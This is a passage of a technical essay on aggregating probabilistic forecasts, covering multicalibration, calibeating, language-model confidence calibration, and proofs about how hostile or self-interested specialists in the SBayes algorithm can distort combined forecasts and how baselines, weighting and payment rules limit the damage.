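A shift can spoil the calibration of an overlapping group, so it isn't obvious that the process ever stops. The proof tracks the squared distance between the forecasts and the true probabilities. If a cell contains m cases and its average is off by d, shifting it changes the sum of squares by

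Σ(pᵢ − xᵢ)² − Σ(pᵢ − xᵢ − d)² = 2d Σ(pᵢ − xᵢ) − md² = md²,

because the differences pᵢ − xᵢ add up to md. So every shift brings the forecasts closer to the truth overall, whatever it does to the calibration of other groups.

The average squared distance starts at no more than 0.25. If the algorithm shifts only cells that contain at least 1% of all cases and are off by at least five percentage points, each shift reduces the average by at least 0.01 × 0.05² = 0.000025, so there can be at most 10,000 shifts, however many groups there are. The argument still works when the averages are estimated from a sample, but with larger constants.

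By the same argument, multicalibration reduces accuracy only a little. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that the procedure can start from any existing predictor and produce multicalibrated forecasts whose mean squared error is at most 6α higher than that predictor's. If the forecasts change a lot, they become more accurate.

The algorithm found the right probability for foggy winter mornings even though they weren't a listed group, but it can't always do this. If the four true probabilities were 20%, 80%, 80% and 20%, the flight would leave on time 50% of the time on foggy mornings, on winter mornings and overall. A constant forecast of 50% would then be perfectly multicalibrated but wrong by 30 percentage points every morning.

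### The price of more groups

The number of cases needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, G, but the tolerance, α, and the size of the smallest group matter much more. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' bound is proportional to ln G / (α^5.5 γ^1.5), where γ is now the smallest group's share of the population. For 1,000 groups with α and γ both at 5%, that is about nine billion cases, ignoring constants. This is an upper limit, and real data sets often need far fewer.

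The algorithm needs more data partly because the cells it checks depend on its earlier shifts. It chooses later checks using results from the same data, which makes overfitting more likely. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit the overfitting with methods from differential privacy, which restrict how much each result can reveal about any single case.

The method's running time grows in proportion to the number of groups. A much faster method for arbitrary collections of groups would provably also solve a learning problem that cryptographers have reason to believe is hard.

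Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, propose cheaper versions. All of them require that, for every group,

|E[c(x) w(f(x)) (y − f(x))]| ≤ α,

where f(x) is the forecast, y is the outcome, and c(x) is 1 inside the group and 0 outside. The versions differ in the weights w they test. With w = 1 alone, the condition is *multiaccuracy*, meaning that the average forecast in each group matches the frequency of the event. Full multicalibration uses a separate w for every narrow range of forecasts.

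Degree-two multicalibration adds one test to multiaccuracy, with w equal to the forecast itself. Suppose every case in a group has a true probability of 50%, and a predictor assigns 100% to half of them and 0% to the rest. The predictor passes the multiaccuracy test because its average is right, but the expectation in the added test is −0.25 instead of zero. Gopalan and colleagues prove that this test rules out such overconfidence in general. With 20 forecast ranges, full multicalibration requires 20 conditions per group, while degree-two multicalibration requires two. The reduction is much larger when there are many possible outcomes, because the data needed for full multicalibration grows exponentially with their number.

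### Multicalibrating the confidence of language models

Tests of language models' confidence often use only overall scores. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang (2026) asked 15 models to state how confident they were in their answers. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best Brier score, 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, far worse than the 0.1875 expected from guessing among four options and always claiming 25% confidence. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated. An overall score can't show whether a model's confidence is reliable on a particular group of questions, such as medical ones.

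In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) corrected confidence scores for answers by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They grouped the answers by topic and by features of the model's written reasoning, such as statements of uncertainty or checks of a step. Another language model labelled these features. The table shows Brier scores on questions that they hadn't used to fit the corrections. MMLU and MMLU-Pro are collections of exam questions, and the other two datasets contain factual questions.

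| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Overall calibration | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary calibration, which uses no groups. Adding the reasoning groups to the topic groups reduced the score by another 4.5% to 15%.

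Calibration by topic can hide errors within a topic, as it did for computer-security questions. After calibration by topic, answers with a stated confidence of 70–80% were right 74.7% of the time. Within that group, the 34 answers whose reasoning had considered several plausible options were right only half the time, and the other 53 were right 90.6% of the time. The numbers are small, but this is the same kind of error as in the "smoke alarm" example, where the pool's 70% was right overall but wrong in every round.

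Fedorova and colleagues prove that extra groups can improve accuracy only if they expose errors that the existing groups leave uncorrected or correct later. The corrections also need labelled answers to the kind of question they are intended for, and each set of corrections worked best on the benchmark that supplied its data.

### Calibration online and the fixed-point problem

An online forecaster has to correct its errors as it goes. One way is to add correction specialists, as in the two-coin example, but have them wake according to the aggregator's own forecast. For instance, one specialist could wake and forecast 75% whenever the aggregator forecasts 70%.

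But the aggregator's forecast depends on which specialists are awake, and that now depends on the forecast, so there may be no consistent forecast. Suppose one specialist wakes when the forecast is below 50% and predicts 60%, while another wakes when it is 50% or more and predicts 40%. If they are the only specialists, no forecast matches the prediction of the specialist it wakes.

If an adversary sees each forecast and makes it rain exactly when the forecast chance of rain is below 50%, no deterministic forecaster can be calibrated, whichever specialists it combines.

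Randomising solves the problem, provided the adversary has to choose the weather before seeing the random draw. A simple method, which Foster and Hart call forecast hedging, allows only certain forecasts, such as multiples of 10% from 0% to 100%. For each level, it keeps a running total of the number of times it rained when that level was forecast, minus the number of times the forecasts implied. The total for 0% can't be negative and the total for 100% can't be positive. So either some level has a total of zero, and the method uses that level, or a level with a positive total is immediately below one with a negative total.

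Suppose the total is +6 for 40% and −3 for 50%. The method forecasts 40% with probability one third and 50% with probability two thirds, so the weighted totals cancel (6 × ⅓ = 3 × ⅔). Whether or not it rains, the sum of the squared totals rises by less than 0.7 on average. If the method had simply forecast 40% and it had rained, the sum would have risen by 7.56. The totals therefore stay small compared with the number of rounds, apart from an error that shrinks as the levels get closer together.

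To extend the method to groups, the forecaster keeps a total for each combination of group and level, and balances the sum of the totals for the groups that contain the current case.

The alternative to randomising is to let specialists wake gradually. In the example with no consistent forecast, the first specialist could gradually fall asleep and the second gradually wake as the forecast rises from 45% to 55%. At 50% both are half awake and their average is 50%, so the forecast is consistent. With gradual waking, the aggregator's forecast varies continuously with its own trial value, so a consistent forecast always exists. The resulting guarantee, called *continuous calibration*, is weaker because it pools forecasts with nearby values instead of checking each exact value separately.

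### Calibeating

Forecast hedging guarantees calibration without any knowledge of the weather, so a skilled forecaster who switched to it would lose the benefit of that skill. Foster and Hart's *calibeating* adds calibration while preserving skill. In its simplest form, it replaces each forecast with the frequency of rain on previous days with the same forecast. If it rained on 40% of the days when a forecaster said 70%, the corrected forecast for the next such day is 40%.

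*Proper Calibeating* (2026) writes the guarantee, leaving out small errors, as

B(c) ≤ R(b) = B(b) − K(b),

where b is the original forecaster, c is the corrected one, B is the Brier score, R is the refinement score and K is the calibration error. The correction thus beats the original by at least the original's calibration error, even if an adversary chooses both the weather and the original forecasts. Take a forecaster who says 75% on days when it always rains and 25% on days when it never does. The Brier score is 0.0625, all of it calibration error, and the corrected score tends to zero.

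Chen and colleagues explain this as running a separate learner for each forecast value, each designed to match the best constant forecast for its own rounds. The small error in the total loss is proportional to Q ln T, where Q is the number of different forecast values and T is the number of rounds. For 11 values and 10,000 rounds, this error is about 0.01 per round, ignoring constants. They also prove that no method can do substantially better.

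The corrected forecasts may not be calibrated, a problem Foster and Hart fixed with a randomised version. For yes-or-no events, Chen and colleagues give the first algorithm that is calibrated while keeping the logarithmic error. They also show how to calibeat N forecasters at once, by correcting each one separately and combining the results with an ordinary expert algorithm. This adds only a term proportional to ln N.

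The same construction works for specialists under log loss or squared error. We correct each specialist using its own awake rounds, then give the corrected forecasts to a specialist algorithm. On those rounds, the aggregator's loss is then at most slightly above the specialist's refinement score. The two specialists that gave a fair coin a 90% chance of heads would soon have their forecasts corrected to about 50%.

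### Calibration for each set of awake specialists

Correcting each specialist separately doesn't calibrate the pooled forecast. In the two-coin example, both forecasters were already calibrated, and the right correction depended on which of them were awake. An aggregator can therefore treat each possible set of awake forecasters as a group and aim for multicalibration across all these groups.

With 20 specialists there are 1,048,575 nonempty awake sets. If the aggregator uses ten forecast levels, there are over ten million cells. Estimating the frequency in one cell to within about ten percentage points takes around 100 rounds, so estimating it in every cell would take about a billion.

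The logarithm in the bounds doesn't help much here. Each round has exactly one awake set, so if a million sets occur, the typical set gets about one round in a million. The bound of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues grows as the smallest group's share falls, and this outweighs the benefit of ln G growing slowly. Sun and colleagues similarly prove that learning separately for each combination of group memberships performs poorly when there are many groups.

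Correction specialists illustrate the trade-off. Suppose that for each awake set and each of ten forecast levels, we add ten specialists with different corrected forecasts. That makes about 105 million specialists and a regret limit of 18.5 nats. If the aggregator forecasts 70% when the truth is 90%, as in the two-coin example, the guarantee allows this error for about 160 rounds on average in each cell. The main obstacle is that most awake sets will never occur 160 times. Memory is a smaller problem, because a program can wait to create a specialist until its awake set first occurs.

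Smaller families of groups are workable:

- **Each specialist awake or asleep.** This gives 40 groups for 20 specialists. It would have been enough to correct the "smoke alarm" pool.
- **Each pair awake together.** There are 190 pairs. They can reveal which specialists share information, if the pairs are awake together often enough.
- **The number awake.** This gives 20 groups that don't overlap, so simple calibeating works. With ten forecast levels there are 200 cells, and the error over a million rounds is about 0.003 per round, ignoring constants.
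- **Common awake sets.** At most 100 sets can each cover 1% or more of the rounds, and everything else can share one group.

The first three families together contain 250 groups. With the same ten levels and ten corrections, the regret limit falls from 18.5 to 10.1 nats, and the error in the example can last for only about 87 rounds. These groups are also much larger, so they accumulate that many rounds sooner.

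None of these families guarantees calibration on every exact awake set, for the same reason that checking fog and winter wasn't enough in the 20% and 80% example. Suppose two specialists are each awake half the time, independently, and the event happens 80% of the time when exactly one is awake and 20% of the time otherwise. A constant forecast of 50% would be calibrated over the cases where either specialist is awake and over the cases where that specialist is asleep, yet it would be off by 30 percentage points on every exact awake set. Grouping cases by the number of specialists awake would expose this error, but someone has to choose that grouping, and with 20 specialists there are far too many possible awake sets to check them all.

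## Proofs about how much harm a specialist can do by choosing when to speak

The regret bounds for SBayes hold even if hostile specialists choose when to speak. But a specialist can keep regret small by making the aggregator as wrong as itself. Freund and colleagues didn't analyse hostile or faulty specialists, but their update rule and theorem imply much of what such specialists can do. The SBayes examples below are derived from that rule and theorem and are not published results.

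### A specialist that speaks alone

If only one specialist is awake, SBayes repeats its forecast, even if the specialist's weight is a millionth.

When only one specialist speaks, it and the aggregator give the outcome the same probability x, so the update multiplies the specialist's weight by x/x = 1. If this happens on 100 rounds, and each time the specialist gives a 1% chance to an event that then happens, the aggregator loses 461 nats and the specialist keeps all its weight. The awake-round regret is zero, so the guarantee holds even though every forecast was terrible.

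Carl's lie about the even flip was an example of this, but it can also happen without a lie. An overconfident program that never abstains will often be the only specialist making a prediction on unfamiliar cases. This happens more often when the other specialists are more careful to abstain outside their competence.

Silence costs a specialist nothing either, because SBayes leaves sleepers' weights alone.

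### Limiting the harm with a baseline predictor

With a baseline predictor that always gives a forecast, no specialist is ever the only one to speak. Suppose the baseline has half the weight and 1,000 specialists share the rest equally. If only one specialist speaks, and it gives a 1% chance to an event to which the baseline gives 90%, the combined forecast is 89.9%. If the event happens, the specialist's weight falls by a factor of 90.

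The total harm is also limited. The regret theorem shows that if a baseline starts with weight b, the aggregator's total log loss exceeds the baseline's by at most ln(1/b), or 0.69 nats for b = ½. This bound holds for any number of hostile specialists, even if they coordinate and know every outcome in advance.

A larger b lowers the cap, but it leaves less weight for honest specialists:

| Baseline's starting weight | Cap on total loss above the baseline's | Regret limit for each of 1,000 specialists |
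|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 7.6 |
| 90% | 0.105 | 9.2 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 11.5 |

The cap is only as useful as the baseline. If the baseline is bad, the aggregator can be just as bad.

Similar protection is possible for other losses. *Semi-Cyclic Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2019) gives an algorithm for bounded losses that starts with nearly all the weight on one chosen expert and keeps the regret against that expert constant. *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?* (2026) uses a related algorithm for bidding in repeated auctions. The bidder never falls more than a constant behind one fixed strategy, while its regret against all the others grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number of rounds.

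### Registering copies

The baseline's share has to be fixed in advance. In the theorem of Mourtada and Maillard for specialists that arrive over time, the regret limit under log loss is

ln(total starting weight of everyone registered / own starting weight).

If every specialist starts with the same weight, the aggregator can fall at most ln 10 = 2.3 nats behind a baseline that runs alongside nine other specialists. Someone who registers 990 copies of another specialist raises this cap to 6.9 nats and can cause most of that loss in a single round. If only the baseline and the copies are awake on the first round, and the baseline gives an event 99% while the copies give it 1%, the forecast is 1.1%. When the event happens, the aggregator falls 4.5 nats behind the baseline. With half the starting weight reserved for the baseline, the forecast would be 50% and the aggregator would fall only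 0.68 nats behind.

Reserving half the weight for the baseline doesn't protect the nine honest specialists, because the other half is split between them and the copies. The regret limit for each honest specialist rises from 2.9 to 7.6 nats.

If specialists keep arriving, each round's newcomers can share a fixed allowance of starting weight. Suppose the baseline starts with a weight of 1 and the newcomers on round t share 1/(t(t + 1)). The allowances never total more than 1, so the cap stays at 0.69 nats however many copies arrive. But late specialists start with very little weight. For one of five that arrive on round 500, the limit is 14.7 nats, compared with 10.1 under the more generous weights in the earlier example of late arrivals.

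Another defence is to give each owner a fixed weight to divide among its specialists. *Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm against Strategic Replication* (Shin, Lee and Ok, 2021) applies a similar idea to a platform that repeatedly picks one registered item and pays its owner. Under a standard algorithm that tries every item, each owner always gains by adding copies. The paper's algorithm picks an owner first and then one of that owner's items, which removes the gain from copying. Picking owners at random would also remove that gain, but the platform would never stop picking owners whose items are bad.

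These methods need to know who owns which predictor, but an attacker may have many fake identities. In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami (2008) cap the harm each rater can do at the credit it has already earned plus c/n, so an attacker with n identities can do at most c of net harm. The method has to ignore an amount of information from each honest rater that grows as log(n/c), and they prove that no method with the same protection can avoid this loss in the worst case. If identities are unlimited, any protected system has to ignore honest raters completely.

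SBayes has the same trade-off. If the baseline starts with a weight of 1 − c and n identities share the rest, the cap is about c and each specialist's regret limit is ln(n/c). The last row of the table shows both values for n = 1,000 and c = 0.01.

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2016) proves a limit on the damage each malicious or incompetent user can do. The limit holds for every group of honest users at once, even if the groups have incompatible tastes. Since it applies to each user separately, an attacker with more identities can presumably do more damage in total.

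### Earning credit and then spending it

A specialist can build up weight by being right and then use it to distort one forecast. Suppose a baseline and a specialist start with equal weights, and the specialist gets ahead by ln 9 = 2.20 nats. Four rounds are enough if the baseline always forecasts 50% and the specialist gives 99% to each outcome that occurs. The specialist then gives a 1% chance to an event to which the baseline gives 99%, and the event happens.

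| Stage | Baseline's weight | Specialist's weight | Aggregator's lead over the baseline (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| After the specialist gains 2.20 nats | 10% | 90% | 1.61 |
| After the bad forecast | 92% | 8% | −0.61 |

On the last round, the aggregator gives the event a probability of 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.108. It loses 2.22 nats more than the baseline on that round, so it goes from leading to trailing by 0.61 nats, which is within the cap of 0.69 nats.

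This strategy is easier when the specialist can abstain. It can speak only when it is sure of the answer, then stay silent, which leaves its weight unchanged, until the round it wants to distort. If the last round decides whether to evacuate a town, a lead from a few routine forecasts doesn't make up for a bad forecast in that round. If that round matters 1,000 times as much as the others, the aggregator ends up about 2,200 weighted nats behind.

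Under log loss, the cap applies to the running total, so repeating the cycle doesn't raise it. Absolute error with a fixed learning rate has no such cap. *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) studies an aggregator with one honest expert and one malicious expert who knows every outcome. Suppose the honest expert is right 80% of the time and each mistake halves an expert's weight relative to the other. If the malicious expert has to plan its lies in advance, the aggregator's average error tends to 0.20 per round, the same as the honest expert's.

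A malicious expert that can adapt does more harm by lying when the weights are equal and telling the truth when its own weight has fallen to a third. The average error is then 0.227, however long the game lasts. Bayraktar and colleagues prove that no strategy can raise the average error above 0.36, and that shrinking the learning rate over time brings it back to 0.20.

### Picking easy questions

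A forecaster can also look better than it is by staying silent on some questions. Suppose half of all questions are easy, about events with a 95% chance of happening, and half are hard, about events with a 60% chance. The baseline forecasts these probabilities. A generalist copies the baseline on every question, and a picker copies it only on easy ones. A true specialist answers only hard questions, but has extra information that separates them into events with a 90% chance and events with a 10% chance.

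| Forecaster | Average log loss | Baseline's loss on the same rounds | Lead over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.436 | 0.436 | 0 |
| Picker | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0 |
| True specialist | 0.325 | 0.673 | 0.348 |

The forecaster that picks easy questions has the best average score but adds no information. Comparing each forecaster with others on the same rounds shows that only the specialist adds information. SBayes compares forecasters this way, so a specialist gains no weight by repeating the aggregator's forecast on easy questions.

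*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) also uses relative scores. It subtracts each forecaster's Brier score on a question from the average score on that question, then divides by the standard deviation. For days before someone's first forecast, it fills in the participants' median score, much as a sleeping specialist "goes with the rest". A forecaster could still inflate this kind of score by entering only questions that the other participants forecast poorly, but this isn't a problem for an aggregator, because those are the questions where its forecasts need improving.

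A specialist can also protect an undeserved record by stopping while it is ahead, but SBayes limits its chance of getting far ahead by luck. If the baseline's probabilities are correct, the expected ratio of the specialist's weight to the baseline's stays the same from one round to the next, whatever the specialist predicts and whenever it chooses to sleep. A specialist with no information beyond the baseline's therefore has at most a one-in-nine chance of ever gaining the 2.20 nats in the earlier example. Among a hundred such specialists, however, about eleven could gain that much by luck.

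### Published work on strategic silence

Very little published work deals with experts that strategically choose when to speak. There seems to be no published proof about specialists that do this in an algorithm such as SBayes. Resnick and Sami list adjusting for selection bias as a problem for future work. Research on self-interested experts mostly concerns misreported probabilities, as in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) and *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020). In *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023), every expert has to report in every round.

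The closest result is by Azar, Ban and Mansour (2016), in *When should an expert make a prediction?*. A market's estimate of some quantity, such as a future price, drifts randomly towards the true value. An expert has a better estimate and may announce it once, at any time. The reward is the improvement in log score over the market's forecast. With t periods left, the expected reward for speaking immediately is

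(y − x)²/(2t) − ½(q + ln(1 − q)),

where x is the market's estimate, y is the expert's, and q is the share of the market's uncertainty that the expert's knowledge removes. With q = 0.5 and 100 periods left, the expert expects 0.10 nats if the estimates agree and 0.60 if they differ by 10. So an expert who happens to agree with the market does better to wait for a disagreement.

Azar and colleagues prove that the expert's best policy is to speak once the gap exceeds a threshold, and that this threshold is higher for better experts. The public may therefore wait longest for the best information, even though the expert never lies.

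Allowing revisions removes this reason to wait. Ban, Azar and Mansour (2017), in *The Strategy of Experts for Repeated Predictions*, find that an expert who may revise does best by making a new, truthful prediction after every new signal. But they also cite earlier work in other settings, where people who could predict more than once did better by bluffing or hiding information.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

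A specialist could gain weight on questions that resolve quickly and use it to skew the combined forecast on questions that never resolve. It would lose no weight for doing so, because weights are updated only when an outcome is known. The baseline cap also covers only rounds with known outcomes.

Long delays in learning outcomes cause similar trouble. If the specialist with 90% of the weight repeats its bad forecast in ten rounds before the first outcome arrives, the aggregator ends up 20.5 nats behind the baseline, about 30 times the cap. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) shows that when delays have no upper limit, even an optimal forecaster's average regret may never shrink to zero.

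*Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) proves that payment schemes that otherwise reward honesty stop doing so if forecasters prefer earlier rewards and are paid only when the event occurs. Data from a forecasting tournament gave strong evidence that people respond to the resulting incentive to misreport.

### Forecasts that influence outcomes

Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the published forecast is 5%, but publishing 90% would start a run that makes failure 90% likely. A specialist that gets the aggregator to publish 90% causes great harm, even though its forecast is perfectly calibrated. If the bank fails, the specialist gains weight at the expense of a baseline that forecast 5%.

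The regret bounds still hold, because they allow the outcome to depend on the forecast. But in these bounds the baseline is scored on what happened after the aggregator published its own forecast, not on what would have happened if it had published the baseline's forecast instead. The cap therefore doesn't limit the harm from causing the run.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) defines regret the same way, scoring rival experts on the outcomes that followed the agent's own forecasts. By that definition, always publishing 5% and always publishing 90% both have zero regret.

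### Weighting rounds by what is at stake

One defence against a specialist that saves its credit for an important round is to give that round a larger stake, as *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* allows. If the baseline has weight b, the cap on harm is then the largest stake times ln(1/b).

If the largest stake is 1,000, the aggregator learns 1,000 times more slowly from routine rounds with a stake of 1. In the earned-credit example, a lead of 2.20 nats then gives the specialist 50.05% of the weight instead of 90%. The forecast on the important round is 50% instead of 10.8%, and the weighted deficit is about 680 nats instead of 2,200. Giving the baseline 99% of the starting weight would lower the cap on the deficit to 10 nats.

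With this protection, an honest specialist needs about 3,200 successful routine forecasts to gain 90% of the weight, instead of four. The protection also requires someone to recognise the important round in advance.

### Limiting influence and letting credit expire

The aggregator could instead limit a specialist's share of the forecast to one half. On the bad round, it would then forecast 50% and lose 0.69 nats instead of 2.23. But if an honest specialist keeps correctly forecasting 99% while the baseline forecasts 50%, the aggregator can never go above 74.5%, so it loses 0.28 nats more than the specialist every round. Resnick and Sami avoid a permanent limit by letting each rater's influence grow with its past contributions, but a rater can still build up influence and then use it to do harm.

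Credit can also decay over time. *A new Hedging algorithm and its application to inferring latent random variables* (2008) lets experts abstain but steadily discounts their past gains, so an expert's credit shrinks toward zero if it keeps abstaining. At a discount of 1% per round, the credit halves every 69 rounds. This limits how long a hostile specialist can wait before using its credit, but an honest specialist on rare events would lose nearly all its credit between events.

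### Requiring several specialists to be awake

An aggregator could refuse to forecast unless at least two specialists are awake. Suppose 20 specialists are each awake on a random 5% of rounds. At least one is awake on 64% of rounds, but at least two are awake on only 26%, so the rule discards most of the rounds on which a competent specialist is available. Requiring three would leave only 8% of rounds. An owner could also satisfy the rule by entering copies of one specialist, unless the specialists must have different owners.

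Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, use agreement more flexibly. Their program imitates a human, using many models of how the human might act. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the leading models gives it, and asks the human with the probability left over. For example, if three leading models give "yes" probabilities of 90%, 80% and 30%, the program says "yes" with probability 30%, says "no" with probability 10%, and asks the human 60% of the time.

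Any event that is sufficiently unlikely when the human is in control provably remains unlikely when the program is, while requests for help become rare. In a toy example with about half a million models, the program asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps. The guarantee requires the true model to be on the list and, with high probability, to stay among the leading ones. Applied to specialists, the method would stop a single bad one from controlling the forecast, but any specialist with enough weight could force the aggregator to ask for help by disagreeing.

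### Deciding in advance when a specialist speaks

If specialists must declare their area of competence before seeing any cases, they can't stay silent to protect their weight. But a specialist that can see the aggregator's likely forecast can copy it, which has the same effect on its weight as staying silent. Specialists therefore have to forecast without seeing the others' predictions.

Advance declaration also discards useful knowledge, because a forecaster may not discover that it doesn't know the answer to a case until it reads it, and would then have to guess. A hostile specialist can still declare a narrow area, such as one company's bankruptcy, and lie about it.

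### Paying for well-judged silence

Payments can encourage specialists to stay silent when they are unsure. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, mix questions with known answers into a worker's task and base the pay on those. For a confidence threshold T, each correct answer multiplies the pay by 1/T, a skipped question leaves it unchanged, and a wrong answer reduces it to the minimum. With T = 80%, three such questions and a maximum of $1, someone who skips all three gets 51 cents, and each correct answer raises the pay by 25%. Answering with confidence p multiplies the expected pay by p/0.8, so answering is worthwhile only if p is above 80%.

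Shah and Zhou prove that this is the only payment rule that makes workers answer exactly when their confidence is above the threshold and pays the minimum when every attempted answer is wrong. The proof assumes that workers care only about expected pay, though they also extend the results to workers who value money differently. A specialist with a large enough outside bet would ignore the payment. The method also needs test questions with known answers, which specialists can't tell apart from the real questions.

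### Letting the aggregator abstain

The aggregator can also decline to forecast when the awake specialists have no record on similar cases, which matters most if one mistake could be irreparable. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) point out that most regret guarantees assume that all mistakes are recoverable. They treat each round's payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and try to maximise the product of the payoffs while asking a mentor a limited number of questions. An average payoff of 0.999 over 1,000 rounds gives a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe if every round's payoff is 0.999, but no chance if one round's payoff is 0 and the rest are 1.

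*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies a learner that can abstain when a single action could do lasting damage. The learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, but the proof assumes that cases are independent draws from one distribution. A hostile specialist that chooses when to speak could violate this assumption.

Abstaining helps only if there is a safe default or someone competent to ask. Whenever a decision is urgent, an attacker who benefits from delay could also trigger abstention by waking a specialist with no record or by provoking disagreement.

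## Proofs about when experts gain by misreporting their beliefs

An aggregator's weights can also serve as a ranking of its experts. Freeman and colleagues give the example of FiveThirtyEight, which published ratings of pollsters and gave better-rated ones more influence when it combined their polls into election forecasts. A pollster rated this way may care more about its rating than its accuracy.

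The proofs in this section concern experts who want only influence, meaning a larger weight or a better chance of having their forecast selected. An algorithm is *incentive-compatible*, or truthful, if such an expert does best by reporting its actual belief. The proofs don't cover an expert like Carl, who would give up influence to win a side bet.

Roughgarden and Schrijvers raised the question of when experts gain by misreporting in 2017. They measured an expert's influence by its raw weight, before the algorithm rescales the weights to add up to one. If the loss is proper and the algorithm multiplies each weight by 1 − η × loss, an expert maximises its expected raw weight by reporting honestly, because that minimises its expected loss. Absolute error isn't proper. For that loss, they showed that, under mild restrictions, no randomised algorithm based on such weights can make its average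 regret shrink to zero, as Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta (2024) recount in *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning*.

But raw weight is a poor measure of influence, because doubling every expert's weight leaves the combined forecast unchanged. Freeman and colleagues therefore assume that experts care about their share of the total weight. Under that assumption, a proper loss is no longer enough to prevent experts from gaining by misreporting their beliefs.

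### How rescaling rewards exaggeration

Suppose two experts have equal weights. After each round, the algorithm multiplies each weight by e^(−5 × squared error) and rescales the weights to sum to 1. The first expert believes that an event has a 70% chance, and the second reports 50%. When the first expert reports 70%, the derivative of its expected next weight with respect to its report is about +0.076, so it gains by overstating the probability. Its expected next weight is highest when it reports about 82%.

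The table compares this with the linear update described below, run at a learning rate of 0.5.

| Update | First expert's report | Its weight if the event happens | Its weight if not | Expected weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 70% | 69.0% | 23.1% | 55.2% |
| Exponential | 82% | 74.8% | 10.8% | 55.6% |
| Linear | 70% | 52.0% | 47.0% | 50.5% |
| Linear | 82% | 52.7% | 44.7% | 50.3% |

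Under the exponential update, a weight becomes less sensitive to further losses as it approaches zero. If the event doesn't happen, an honest expert's weight has already fallen to 23%. The penalty for overstating is therefore softer, because a slightly larger error reduces the weight less than the same error would at 69%. Overstating gains the expert only 0.4 percentage points of weight, but it gives the aggregator a forecast that is 12 points off.

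Rivals' forecasts can also create an incentive to misreport. In an example from Freeman and colleagues, one expert believes 50% and all the others report 0%. If the event happens, the others lose much of their raw weight, so each unit of the first expert's raw weight becomes a larger share of the total. The expert therefore gains by reporting a probability above 50%. With three experts and weights multiplied by 1 − 0.5 × squared error, its best report is about 53%.

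SBayes can give a much stronger incentive to misreport. Suppose a specialist has 1% of the awake weight and believes 70%, while the other awake experts forecast 50%. Its expected weight after the round is 1.16% if it reports honestly and 1.39% if it reports 100%. These figures follow from the update rule and are not a published result. A specialist that keeps reporting 100% will eventually lose all its weight, but one that looks only one round ahead ignores that.

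### Updates that are linear in the losses

Freeman and colleagues found a remedy in *wagering mechanisms*, in which people stake money on their forecasts and the mechanism redistributes the stakes according to accuracy. They treat weight as money. Each expert stakes a share η of its weight, at most one half, and the mechanism pays out exactly what it takes in. The resulting Weighted-Score Update, or WSU, is

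πᵢ′ = πᵢ (1 − η(ℓᵢ − ℓ̄)),

where πᵢ is the expert's weight, ℓᵢ is its loss, and ℓ̄ is the weighted average of all the experts' losses. Experts with below-average losses gain weight, and the others lose the same amount in total. The weights still add up to one, so the algorithm never has to rescale them.

Raising an expert's loss by one unit lowers its weight in the next round by ηπᵢ(1 − πᵢ). The factor 1 − πᵢ appears because the expert's loss also raises the average loss a little. This rate is the same whether or not the event happens, so an expert who looks one round ahead maximises its expected weight by minimising its expected loss. With a proper loss, it does that by reporting its true belief.

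With K experts, T rounds and a suitable η, WSU's regret is at most 2√(T ln K) for any proper loss between 0 and 1. For 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, that limit is 526, compared with a best limit of 3.5 for honest experts under squared error. WSU also gives weaker protection when a baseline predictor is included. If the baseline starts with half the weight, WSU's total loss over 10,000 rounds can exceed the baseline's by up to 166, compared with 0.35 for the best algorithm that assumes honesty. Freeman and colleagues left open whether a truthful algorithm can do better for losses like squared error. Their theorem also does not cover log loss, which has no upper limit, unless the aggregator bars forecasts near 0% and 100%.

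They tested WSU on forecasts of American football games from a FiveThirtyEight contest. WSU's regret was almost identical to that of the ordinary multiplicative update, though the exponential update did better than both. However, for the 2018–19 season, the test used only the 302 participants, out of 15,702, who forecast all 267 games.

### Experts who plan ahead

Under WSU, experts who care about later rounds can gain by misreporting their beliefs. In a counterexample by Freeman and colleagues, two experts start with equal weights. The first believes the event has a 70% chance in round one and a 60% chance in round two, while the second reports 40% and then 0%. The first expert expects to gain weight in round two, and it will gain the most if the weights are then about equal. It therefore benefits from making a slightly less risky forecast in round one, such as 69.9% instead of 70%. With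 η = 0.5, this raises its expected weight after round two by only about 0.000001. Whether larger gains are possible in other cases was left as an open problem.

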